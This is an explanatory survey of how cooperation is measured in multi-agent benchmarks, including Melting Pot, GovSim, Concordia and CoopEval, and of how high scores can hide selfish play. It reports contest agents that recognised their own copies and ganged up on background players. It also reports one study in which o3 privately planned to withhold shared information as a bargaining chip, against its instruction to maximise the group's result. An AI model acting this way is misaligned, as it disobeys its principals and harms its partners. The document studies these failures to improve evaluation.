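Researchers also measure cooperation by counting cooperative choices, comparing the group's total with the most it could have earned, timing how long a shared resource lasts, and working out how much an agent's partners gain. To calculate these for the Clean Up example, suppose the focal agents spent 24% of their time cleaning, fruit grew for 700 of the 1,000 steps, and the seven players could have earned at most 400 points.

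| Measure | Value in the example | What it misses | Who could top it without cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal return | 25 points | What the other players earn | An agent that exploits generous partners |
| Share of cooperative choices | 24% | Whether the choices helped anyone | An agent that keeps cleaning when there is no need |
| Total as a share of the maximum | 160/400 = 0.40 | Who did the work and who got the reward | A clumsy agent that leaves more for others |
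| Survival of the resource | 70% of the episode | Whether anyone benefited from it | An agent that never harvests, or that drives others away |
| Gain to partners | 8 points each | What the gain cost the focal agents | An idle agent that stays out of the way |

#### Cooperative choices

Counting cooperative choices measures what an agent did, even if its partners spoiled the result. In the prisoner's dilemma the count is simple, because one of the two moves is cooperation by definition. In a richer game, the researcher has to decide which actions count as cooperation. For Clean Up, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) counts the polluted cells that players clean. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a similar count of how often agents give rewards to one another.

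Counting the cells an agent cleans is better than counting how often it uses the cleaning beam, because it can fire the beam at clean water. But cleaning may itself be unnecessary, as in the scenario where four background players clean regardless of what the agent does. An agent that cleaned there would raise its cooperation count while lowering the group's total reward.

A count of harmful choices can also miss overuse. In GovSim, agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. A group that starts with a full lake can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. GovSim's over-usage measure is the percentage of individual catches that exceed this group limit. If five agents each take 20 tons, they empty the lake in a month, but their over-usage is zero because no single catch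 exceeds 50 tons.

In a milder case from the 2024 results, Llama-3-8B had an over-usage of 20.0% and destroyed the resource in the first month, while Claude 3 Opus had an over-usage of 21.0% and kept the resource going for 6.9 months on average. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), over-usage never exceeded 1.08% of harvests, too little to distinguish the experiment's conditions. The study replaced over-usage with the share of rounds in which the group's combined catch exceeds half the stock. This measure detects the five agents taking 20 tons each, but it doesn't identify who took too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies groups with one dominant agent and reports the fraction of the remaining stock that this agent takes each round.

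#### Total welfare

Dividing the group's total by the attainable maximum gives the share of the possible benefit that the players obtained. It also makes results easier to compare. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports GovSim total gains of 207 and 400 for two ways of prompting agents, while the best figure in Piatti and colleagues' study is 66.0. The 66.0 is an average per agent, in a set-up where sustainable fishing gives each agent 120 tons over the year, so a gain of 400 must be on another scale, such as a total for the group.

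GovSim's efficiency measure divides the total catch by 12 × 50 = 600 tons. It caps the result at 1 because a group that fishes sustainably for 11 months can take all 100 tons in the twelfth, for a total of 650. A group that empties the lake at once scores 100/600, or 16.7%, as do four of the six open models in the main results. A group that took about 8 tons a month all year would score the same, but its survival time would be twelve months instead of one.

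The maximum joint reward can be calculated for some games, but it is often unknown. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two players spend chips to reach goals on a board, and the shortest routes give a maximum joint reward of 140. The maximum for Clean Up can't be calculated so simply, so a tester may have to use the best total anyone has achieved, which has the same weakness as min-max normalisation.

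A high total can also come from incompetence. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes runs of an apple-harvesting game in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The group's total was very high because the trees were easier to preserve with one fewer harvester. The researchers discarded these runs and, as an alternative, multiplied the total by equality. In the Clean Up example, equality across all seven players is 0.85, so the total of 160 becomes 136. This only partly solves the problem, because if one of seven players is idle and the rest score equally, equality falls only to 6/7. The weighted total still rises if the idleness raises the group's total by more than a sixth.

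A tester who cares most about the worst-off player can report that player's return, known as Rawlsian welfare, which is 10 in the example. Trivedi and colleagues mention this measure as an alternative to the total.

#### Survival of the resource

GovSim reports how many months the resource lasts and the share of runs in which it lasts all 12. These figures measure whether a group avoids depleting the resource, but agents that never fish would get the maximum score on both.

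*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat et al., 2017) uses an older measure, the average time at which players collect their rewards. If a group picks apples evenly over 1,000 steps, the average is about 500, and it falls if the group strips the trees early. But a group that waited 900 steps and then took everything would score about 950.

Perolat and colleagues tracked this measure and the group's total while agents learned an early version of Commons Harvest. At the start, the agents moved at random and looked restrained because they were bad at finding apples. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total was close to the highest it ever reached. As the agents learned to harvest quickly, they began to exhaust the trees about halfway through each episode, and the total fell to less than half its starting level.

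Both measures later recovered and slightly passed their starting levels because the agents learned to fight rather than share. They hit one another with a beam that puts a player in time-out for 25 steps, so fewer players were harvesting at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. The researchers also measured peace, the average number of players not in time-out, which fell as sustainability rose.

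#### Gain to partners

The change in the partners' return captures an agent's effect on others, which focal return leaves out, but it doesn't distinguish helping from doing nothing. In a harvesting game, an agent that stands still leaves every apple to its partners and may raise their return more than a careful harvester does. An agent that lets others exploit it, such as an unconditional cooperator paired with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, also scores well on this measure.

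One remedy is to require that every player gains. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* checks whether each player earns more than the most it could have earned alone. Returns of 100 and 20 would reach 86% of the maximum joint reward but fail this check if the second player could have earned 30 alone. Smith and colleagues also look for mutual gain when they test language-model agents in conversation.

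#### Combining the measures

Perolat et al. and Piatti et al. both argue that no single number can describe a group with mixed motives, and report their measures separately. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five GovSim measures into one score. Survival time, survival rate and over-usage each have a weight of 2/8, and total gain and equality each have 1/8. Five agents that each caught one ton of fish a month would get full marks on everything except total gain, so they would score at least 0.875 out of 1 while catching only 60 of the 600 tons they could have taken sustainably.

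## Checking that a high score means cooperation

The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked entries only by focal return, relying on scenarios in which cooperation was supposed to raise that return. When they later studied the leading agents, they found that some had scored well at other players' expense.

### The contest

The contest had three phases and used four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming walls. They can also break into other rooms and eliminate the occupants for the rest of the episode.

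| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Teams could not submit anything new in the final phase. Each chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best of them counted. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped, so luck does not explain their order.

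The 51 scenarios in the final test were partly familiar. During the ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 of them and could adjust their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected.

### Cooperative intelligence and the score

The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence across many environments and many kinds of partner. They define it informally as how well an agent achieves its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they take to be the total return of all the players, focal and background. But they calculated the average focal return over the test scenarios, which covers only how well the agents achieve their own goals. Whether a high score also reflected social welfare depended on the choice of scenarios.

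The organisers described that choice in two ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement for entrants, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, states that agents must cooperate to get a high return in the contest's settings. The contest report makes the weaker claim that each scenario allows an agent to achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. A scenario can fit the weaker claim and still give a higher return for selfish play.

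Suppose two focal agents and one background player would each earn 100 points if they left one another alone. If the focal agents instead eliminate the background player, they earn 140 each, but the total for all three falls from 300 to 280. A ranking by focal return would favour the pair that attacked over a pair that played peacefully.

Something similar happened in Territory: Rooms, where recordings show two focal agents working together to eliminate the only background player and then sharing the territory. Trivedi and colleagues also compared focal and background returns for the top 12 teams and found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones. The problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules.

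### The winning rules

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training agents. Several of the rules helped its agents recognise one another.

In Territory: Rooms, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the beam that claims walls. A neighbour that did not perform the same sequence had to be a background player. Two agents that met later fired the claiming beam once as a greeting. A focal agent had only eight others to greet, so any player that fired the beam more than eight times also had to be a background player. The agents then attacked background players when it was safe.

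In Clean Up, the focal agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others harvested for the rest of the episode. The cleaners stopped if they saw enough other players in the water, and left the cleaning to them. Because the agents divided the work only after the episode began, they largely avoided Melting Pot's penalty for agents that can do only one job.

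In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winning team's agents collected red items, which represent defection, and took green ones only if no red was in view. When these focal agents met each other, both sides therefore defected. This also seems to have lowered the team's score, since its entry was the weakest in this game among the eight that Trivedi and colleagues profiled. Another team reported that pure cooperation generally gave a higher focal return here than pure defection. So the game rewarded cooperation over blanket defection, but the winner made up the loss in other substrates.

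The organisers had assumed that agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players. That was reasonable for agents that train only with one another, since they never meet unfamiliar agents during training and have no reason to learn a secret greeting. But a programmer who has read the contest rules has a reason to build one in. At least two other teams also wanted their agents to cooperate with focal players and defect against the rest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though one of them never found a way to tell the two groups apart.

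When every focal agent runs the same program, cooperation among them also requires no sacrifice. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, makes this point about Clean Up games in which one program controls all ten players. The dilemma becomes a scheduling problem, because the programmer sets a goal for the whole group and no player has a separate interest. In Gallego's experiments, when the goal was to maximize the group's total, programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.20 points per step as a group, with an equality of 0.55. When the goal was to maximize the return of the worst-off player, they earned 3.16 with an equality of 0.98. The fairer result came from a different instruction to the system that designed the programs, and it doesn't show how the players would treat unfamiliar agents.

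### Inferring abilities from the scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Marko Tešić and colleagues re-analysed the contest to find out which social abilities contributed to the scores. They used a measurement layout, a type of statistical model introduced in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). It predicts a system's score on a task from the task's demands and the system's abilities.

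The analysis starts from 16 labels that the contest organisers had given the scenarios. Each marks whether a scenario demands something, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues dropped three labels that duplicated others. They also dropped labels that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven labels.

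They then averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 816 results for most entries, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They fitted a separate model to each entry, using 80% of its results. The model has one ability for each label, written θⱼ, and a base chance ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. For scenario i and demand j,

λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario has the demand, and λᵢⱼ = ρ if it does not.

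The expected score is the product of the seven values:

Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇.

The model multiplies the abilities together, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. It is fitted with a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of possible values for each ability and narrows it to those that would make the observed scores likely.

The table gives the estimates for the winner's best entry and one of the lower-scoring entries from team 4, with 94% intervals in brackets.

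| | Winner | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.83 (0.76–0.91) |
| Convention following | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.70 (0.62–0.77) |
| Time pressure | 0.39 (0.31–0.48) | 0.59 (0.46–0.72) |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 (0.30–0.55) | 0.57 (0.38–0.77) |
| Teaching | 0.77 (0.61–0.93) | 0.63 (0.51–0.77) |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) |
| Visitor | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |
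| Base chance | 0.84 (0.83–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.81) |

The two entries' base chances differ only slightly, but the model multiplies up to seven of them together, which widens the gap. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, it predicts a score of 0.837⁷, or 0.29, for the winner and 0.806⁷, or 0.22, for the other entry. If reciprocity is the only demand, the winner's predicted score falls to 0.837⁶ × 0.416, or 0.14, below the other entry's 0.23.

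Other high-scoring entries also tended to have high base chances, and some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward social ability. They suspect this of several trained agents as well as the hand-written winner.

### How well the model predicts

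The researchers tested the layout by comparing its predictions on the remaining 20% of results with those of other models given the same labels. One was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and often predicts well but is hard to interpret. They also compared the layout with a baseline that predicted each entry's average score. The layout and the other models beat this baseline for most entries, and XGBoost was slightly more accurate than the layout. For several entries, none of the models predicted well, so the researchers interpreted an entry's profile only if the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores (R² above 0.25).

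The accuracy of the 2025 layout appears only in a chart. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives numbers for an earlier layout, which used the four substrates and four labels to predict the scores of eight entries. The measure is mean squared error, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Printed average | Average of the eight printed rows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry's average score | 0.042 | 0.055 |
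| Measurement layout | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| XGBoost | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The printed averages do not match the rows above them, but the methods rank in the same order either way. In the recalculated averages, using the layout roughly halved the squared error of the simple average, and XGBoost roughly halved it again. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.23, 0.16 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

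XGBoost had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from all eight entries together, while each layout was fitted to only one entry's 51 scenarios. The test sets were also small, with about five scenarios per entry in each of three repeats. The 2025 study had far more results, but it split them by block rather than by scenario, so blocks from one scenario could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. We therefore can't infer much from its accuracy about scenarios with new kinds of partner.

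### Problems with the labels

Some labels can't be distinguished because they apply to exactly the same scenarios. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism form one such group, and teaching and sanctioning form another. The researchers kept one label from each group, "time pressure" and "teaching", but an entry's estimate for time pressure could equally reflect how it copes with ostracism. Several labels apply to only a few scenarios, which is why the intervals for teaching and forgiveness are wide.

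The estimate for a label may also reflect the substrates in which that label appears. In the public list, players that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The winner was weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its low reciprocity estimate might partly reflect poor play in that game. Tešić and colleagues left substrates out of their model and acknowledge that this could bias the results.

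The link between high scores and high base chances is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model itself partly creates this link. In a scenario with only one of the seven demands, the base chance makes up six of the seven factors in the expected score, so an entry that scores well overall will tend to get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success. A scenario with none of the seven demands may also still require cooperation, since it may have one of the demands that the researchers dropped.

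The estimates also come from focal return, which can be high without cooperation. In one Clean Up scenario, the background players start cleaning if a focal agent does. The contest appendix describes focal agents that lined up to identify one another, cleaned just enough to get the background players to start, and then left to eat. In the model, their points would count as evidence of whatever abilities were listed in the scenario's labels.

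The reversal on reciprocity is better supported because the two entries' intervals are far apart. It shows that the contest's single score did not reflect large differences between entries. Evidence from outside the focal scores is needed to tell whether the entries differ in cooperation.

### Checks for a new test

#### Find out where cooperation pays

Before using a scenario, a tester can fill the focal slots with a cooperative agent, then with a selfish one, and compare the returns. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, gives a fuller comparison. It plots the average returns of a cooperator, C(x), and a defector, D(x), against x, the number of other players who cooperate. Where D(x) is higher than C(x), a player gains by defecting.

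*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) presents these diagrams for new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest in which the players must discover hidden rules. Copies of GPT-6 Luna played all five roles, some prompted to care about the group and others only about their own score. In the harvesting game, a player scored higher by defecting, however many of the others cooperated. In the cleaning game, a player scored higher by defecting when the other four cooperated, but higher by cooperating when the other four defected, because apples grow only if someone cleans. A selfish agent has reason to clean when no one else will, so cleaning in that case is no evidence of concern for others.

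At least three of the contest's 22 public scenarios reward focal agents for taking without giving. In these, the focal agents join players who clean the river whatever others do, players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or players in Territory: Rooms who do nothing. Such scenarios are useful as controls if testers report them separately. In 2023, separate scores would have shown how much of the winner's lead came from such scenarios, for which the labels gave only indirect evidence.

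#### Include simple scripts

The contest compared entries with trained agents and a random player, but not with hand-written programs. A few short programs would have been better reference points. For example, one could grab the nearest reward, another could always cooperate, and a third could recognise its copies and attack everyone else. If the third had beaten the best trained baseline, the organisers would have learned before the contest that a score above 1 did not require cooperation with strangers. Language models have made such programs easy to write.

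In the harvesting game, Guo and colleagues compared eight language models with a script that eats apples as soon as it can. All eight outscored the script, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so clearly. Without this comparison, readers might have mistaken the other six models' scores for evidence of restraint.

A tester can also fill the focal slots with agents from different teams. The winner's greeting would then have failed, and its agents would have had to deal with unfamiliar agents in both the focal and background slots.

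#### Report scores by type of scenario

The two leading teams ranked highest because they scored well in a few substrates, though they did badly in others. A table of scores by substrate would have shown this, and Trivedi and colleagues now think that ranking teams on each substrate would have kept specialists from winning. The overall ranking also hid that an entry from team 11, which was poor overall, did best in Allelopathic Harvest of the eight entries profiled.

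Scores for resident and visitor mode would also have been informative. By the model's estimates, the winner was excellent as a visitor, while Team 4's entry was much weaker in that role. A visitor may do well by adapting to its hosts or by exploiting them, so a tester needs the hosts' returns to interpret that result.

#### Measure the effect on partners

The organisers had the background returns but did not use them in the ranking. If they had, the teams that did well at others' expense would have lost some of their advantage. They now recommend scoring future entries on several measures of welfare. For their next contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, they switched to language-model agents.

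Partner returns still need a reference group because, as *CoopEval* (2026) points out, performance in such games is always relative to a population. Recordings help explain the numbers. In the contest, the videos revealed the coordinated attack in Territory: Rooms. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of 24 mixed-motive games for language models, also examines agents' reasoning and messages, and finds mismatches between the two that scores alone don't show.

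Ranking agents by their own return can also penalise the agent that helps most. Guo and colleagues put five different language models in the same cleaning game. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. The models that cleaned least gained the most from being in the mixed team. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The experiment covered only three sampled versions of the game, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

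## Testing cooperation among language-model agents

Melting Pot's players move around a map without speaking. Language-model agents can bargain, promise and persuade, so testing these abilities requires a world that can respond to whatever an agent writes. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to run such a world.

### How Concordia works

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, which borrows its design from tabletop role-playing games. In those games, one person, the game master, narrates the world and the others play characters in it. In Concordia, the game master is a language model. At each step, an agent reads what its character can observe and replies in plain text with the action it will attempt, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The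 game master decides whether the attempt succeeds, writes what happened, and tells each agent what its character would notice. If two agents attempt incompatible actions, the game master decides the outcome.

The designer of a simulation can choose quantities, called grounded variables, for the game master to track. In a market, one would be the money each character holds. The game master would record every payment and could refuse one that a character can't afford.

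The researchers suggest building agents around three questions, which the model answers from the character's stored memories: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? An agent built this way plays a role rather than calculating which action would bring the highest reward.

### The 2024 contest

The 2024 Concordia contest kept Melting Pot's division into substrates, background players, and resident and visitor modes. Every team wrote its code around the same small model, Gemma 2. The rules limited how often an agent could call the model at each step, so that no team could win by using more computation. Smith and colleagues describe five environments.

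| Environment | What the players do | Skills the organisers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different tastes choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking for higher wages and earning that day's pay | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
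| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and need their own villagers' support | Negotiation, persuasion |

Haggling takes place in Fruitville, where two to four merchants bargain over several rounds. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins for an apple and a buyer can resell it for 5. Any price between 2 and 5 leaves both better off. At a price of 4, the seller gains 2 coins and the buyer gains 1. Each has a reason to push for a better price, but not so hard that the deal fails, because then neither gains anything.

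In one episode, an agent playing Maeve Parsnipvale was selling bruised apples. It said it had paid 2 coins for each, asked for 1.5, and then came down to 1.25. Unless the stated cost was a bluff, a sale at that price would lose 0.75 coins per apple. A language model's summary of the episode still praised the agent's adaptability and called the result a pragmatic agreement. Another summary credited an agent with strong interpersonal skills, although the agent had failed to reach a deal. Summaries like these describe an agent's manner, so a tester also needs the prices to judge how well it bargained.

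In the first stage of the final evaluation, each entry played in 14 new scenarios alongside background players that the teams had not seen. The scenarios varied in time, place and number of players. The organisers ranked the entries using Elo, which turns match results into skill ratings. In the second stage, the five best entries played one another and a baseline called the rational agent.

In the contest's formal design, an agent's score is the share of players in the scenario who act cooperatively. If four of five workers strike, the score is 0.8. Taken literally, this rule also gives 0.8 to a lone visitor who stays at work while four committed strikers walk out. In practice, the scores reflected individual returns. A language model assigned points based on the outcomes the game master described, and the organisers relied on scenarios in which cooperating usually benefited the individual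 agent. They then rescaled the points using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, so an entry's score, unlike a Melting Pot score, doesn't change when someone adds a new agent.

### What the contest found

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Entries came close to 90% of the maximum in one scenario but did poorly in most. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour (recognising and punishing players who don't cooperate), with each requirement cutting the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best entries differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

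The organisers listed persuasion for every environment except Haggling, so a low persuasion score could reflect anything that makes the other four environments harder than Haggling. Coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination, so a score from that environment can't be attributed to any one of them.

The final also reordered the leading entries.

| Agent | Elo rank in the first stage, of 26 | Elo rank in the final, of 6 |
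|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 4 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 |
| Megamind | 1 | 6 |

The winner's code searched for common ground with the other players while tracking its own expected profit. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists with three voting methods, which treat each result as a ballot. All three methods produced the same top three in the same order, but put Megamind fourth and the baseline last. In the first stage, the winner placed anywhere from 2nd to 13th, depending on the method.

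The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page reports that 15 submissions beat the best baseline, which matches the baseline's 16th place. Most of those leads were small, and only five entries were clearly better than the baseline in Smith and colleagues' statistical analysis.

Two entries tried to recognise copies of themselves or likely allies, as the winner of the Melting Pot contest had done. They finished 20th and 23rd in the first stage, so this strategy didn't make up for their other weaknesses.

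Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned the agents too closely to the public set. Teams also found that agents said one thing and then did another, and that the model sometimes produced text unrelated to the scenario. The average of 0.426 therefore describes what entrants could get from a small 2024 model and isn't an estimate of how well current models cooperate.

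### Errors from the game master

A language-model game master adds errors of its own. It may fail to account for an earlier fact, wrongly predict what an action would cause, or give the same action a different outcome in another run.

In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) looked at these errors in 200 short Concordia simulations run with GPT-4o-mini. The agents chose their actions from four options, and the game master then described the effects on each character. When the researchers had the same model rate how well those effects fitted the original scenario, its highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5. Two human annotators checked the ratings.

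The researchers traced some of the errors to how the game master summarises events. It condenses an action into a short statement, then works out the effects from that statement. In one case, the summary left out a character's belief about his sister, and the resulting effect made no sense in the original scenario. GPT-4o-mini is a small 2024 model and was mostly grading its own work, so a newer game master would probably do better than 2.11. But any game master that works from summaries can lose information this way.

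Running more episodes will average out the game master's random errors, but not its systematic ones. For example, a game master that favours long, confident speeches will favour the agents that make them in every episode, so the ranking will partly measure style. To check for this, a tester can record the agents' actions once, have several models act as game master for the same recording, and compare the scores. Leaving arithmetic to ordinary code also helps. In Haggling, the game master could narrate the conversation while a program records the agreed price and calculates each side's profit.

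### One-shot games without a game master

*CoopEval* avoids game-master error because its players choose from a short list of actions and a table fixes the payoffs. It uses four social dilemmas.

- In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it in a pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only half a point of it back.
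- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business that quadruples it. The owner decides whether to share the proceeds, without seeing the investor's choice.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2.

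The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts left out the games' names, replaced the actions with neutral labels, and told each model to maximise its own total points. Every combination of models played three times, and the study collected more than 50,000 decisions. To compare the games, the researchers rescaled the payoffs so that the payoff is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

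When the models played each game only once, their average score was 0.072. All the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

### Whether defecting is a mistake

Given those instructions, defecting is the correct choice in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, because it earns a player 1 more point in the first and half a point more in the second, whatever the others do. The low score therefore shows that the recent models understood the game and pursued the goal they were given.

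Some of GPT-4o's cooperation came from poor reasoning. Sometimes it worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". A simple count of cooperative choices would include those that resulted from this mistake.

In the traveler's dilemma, the best choice depends on what the partner does. The standard argument for naming $2 eliminates the higher amounts one at a time. Naming $5 is never better than naming $4, so a rational player rules it out. Once both players have ruled out $5, the same reasoning rules out $4 and then $3. But this assumes that the partner reasons the same way. Against a partner who names $5 with probability p and $2 otherwise, naming $2 earns 2 + 2p on average and naming $4 earns 6p, so naming $4 is better whenever p is above one half.

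Cooperation in a single round can also make sense if the players think alike, because one player's choice is then evidence of what the other will choose. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests this by telling models how similar their partner is to them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports that cooperation generally rose with the stated similarity. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from relevant tests or from random controls, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others.

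To find out whether a model fails to cooperate when it should, a tester can either change the game so that cooperating serves the player's own interest or tell the agents to pursue the group's interest.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* takes the first option and compares four mechanisms. The prisoner's dilemma shows how three of them work.

In the repeated game, the same players face each other every round, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Steady cooperation earns each player 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. A player who defects in the first round earns 3 points and then 1 in each later round, for an average total of 3 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 7. With these payoffs, the players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

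Under mediation, players may delegate their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows. A good mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate get 2 points each, while a player who refuses and defects against someone who has delegated gets only 1, so refusing brings no advantage.

Under a contract, players agree to payments that depend on what each does. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. For both mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on which proposal to use.

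Under reputation, players meet a new partner each round and see a record of that partner's past games. *CoopEval* tests a short record and a longer one that also covers the partner's earlier partners.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, short record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
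| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps, but no model learns. Repetition reaches 0.992 because the models that cooperated successfully displace the rest. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated.

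Reputation worked poorly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The longer record worked even worse, although in theory it should help players distinguish someone who defects to punish a cheat from someone who simply cheats.

Contracts make individual models' averages harder to interpret, because payments can move points from one player to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557 and was, in the researchers' view, sometimes too nice to models that defected.

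Tewolde, the study's joint lead author, cautions that the study compared only particular versions of each mechanism. Reputation might do better if the agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour, and contracts might do worse without the vote. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which mechanisms these six models could use, but not to how well the mechanisms work in general.

### When helping costs nothing

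Yadav and colleagues took the second option in their information-sharing game, where an agent that withholds help goes against its instructions and gains nothing.

The game lasts 20 rounds. Each of the ten agents always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, and a public list shows which agents have which pieces. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it is finished completes about 204 tasks. The eight models completed between 6% and 79% of that number.

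After separating inability from unwillingness by automating one side of the exchange at a time (see the first section), the researchers tried two remedies. One was a three-line protocol instructing agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. The other was a bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task's value. Every figure in the table is a percentage of perfect play, and the last two columns are calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

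| Model | Competence (requests answered automatically) | Cooperation (requests made automatically) | Ordinary game | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95 | 15 | 17 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95 | 19 | 39 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 71 | 46 | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 | 91 | 65 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 86 | 31 | 37 | 33 |

The bonus made sending profitable for the sender and nearly tripled o3's output. This suggests that o3 had been giving weight to its own revenue despite the instruction to maximise the group's. The agents' private notes support this, as 39% of the entries in o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

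Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness to cooperate. Their results support the claim about bonuses better than the claim about protocols. The protocol helped GPT-5 mini most, a highly competent model whose weakness was cooperation, and did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weakness was competence. One likely reason is that the protocol also includes an instruction to answer requests, which makes it partly an instruction to cooperate.

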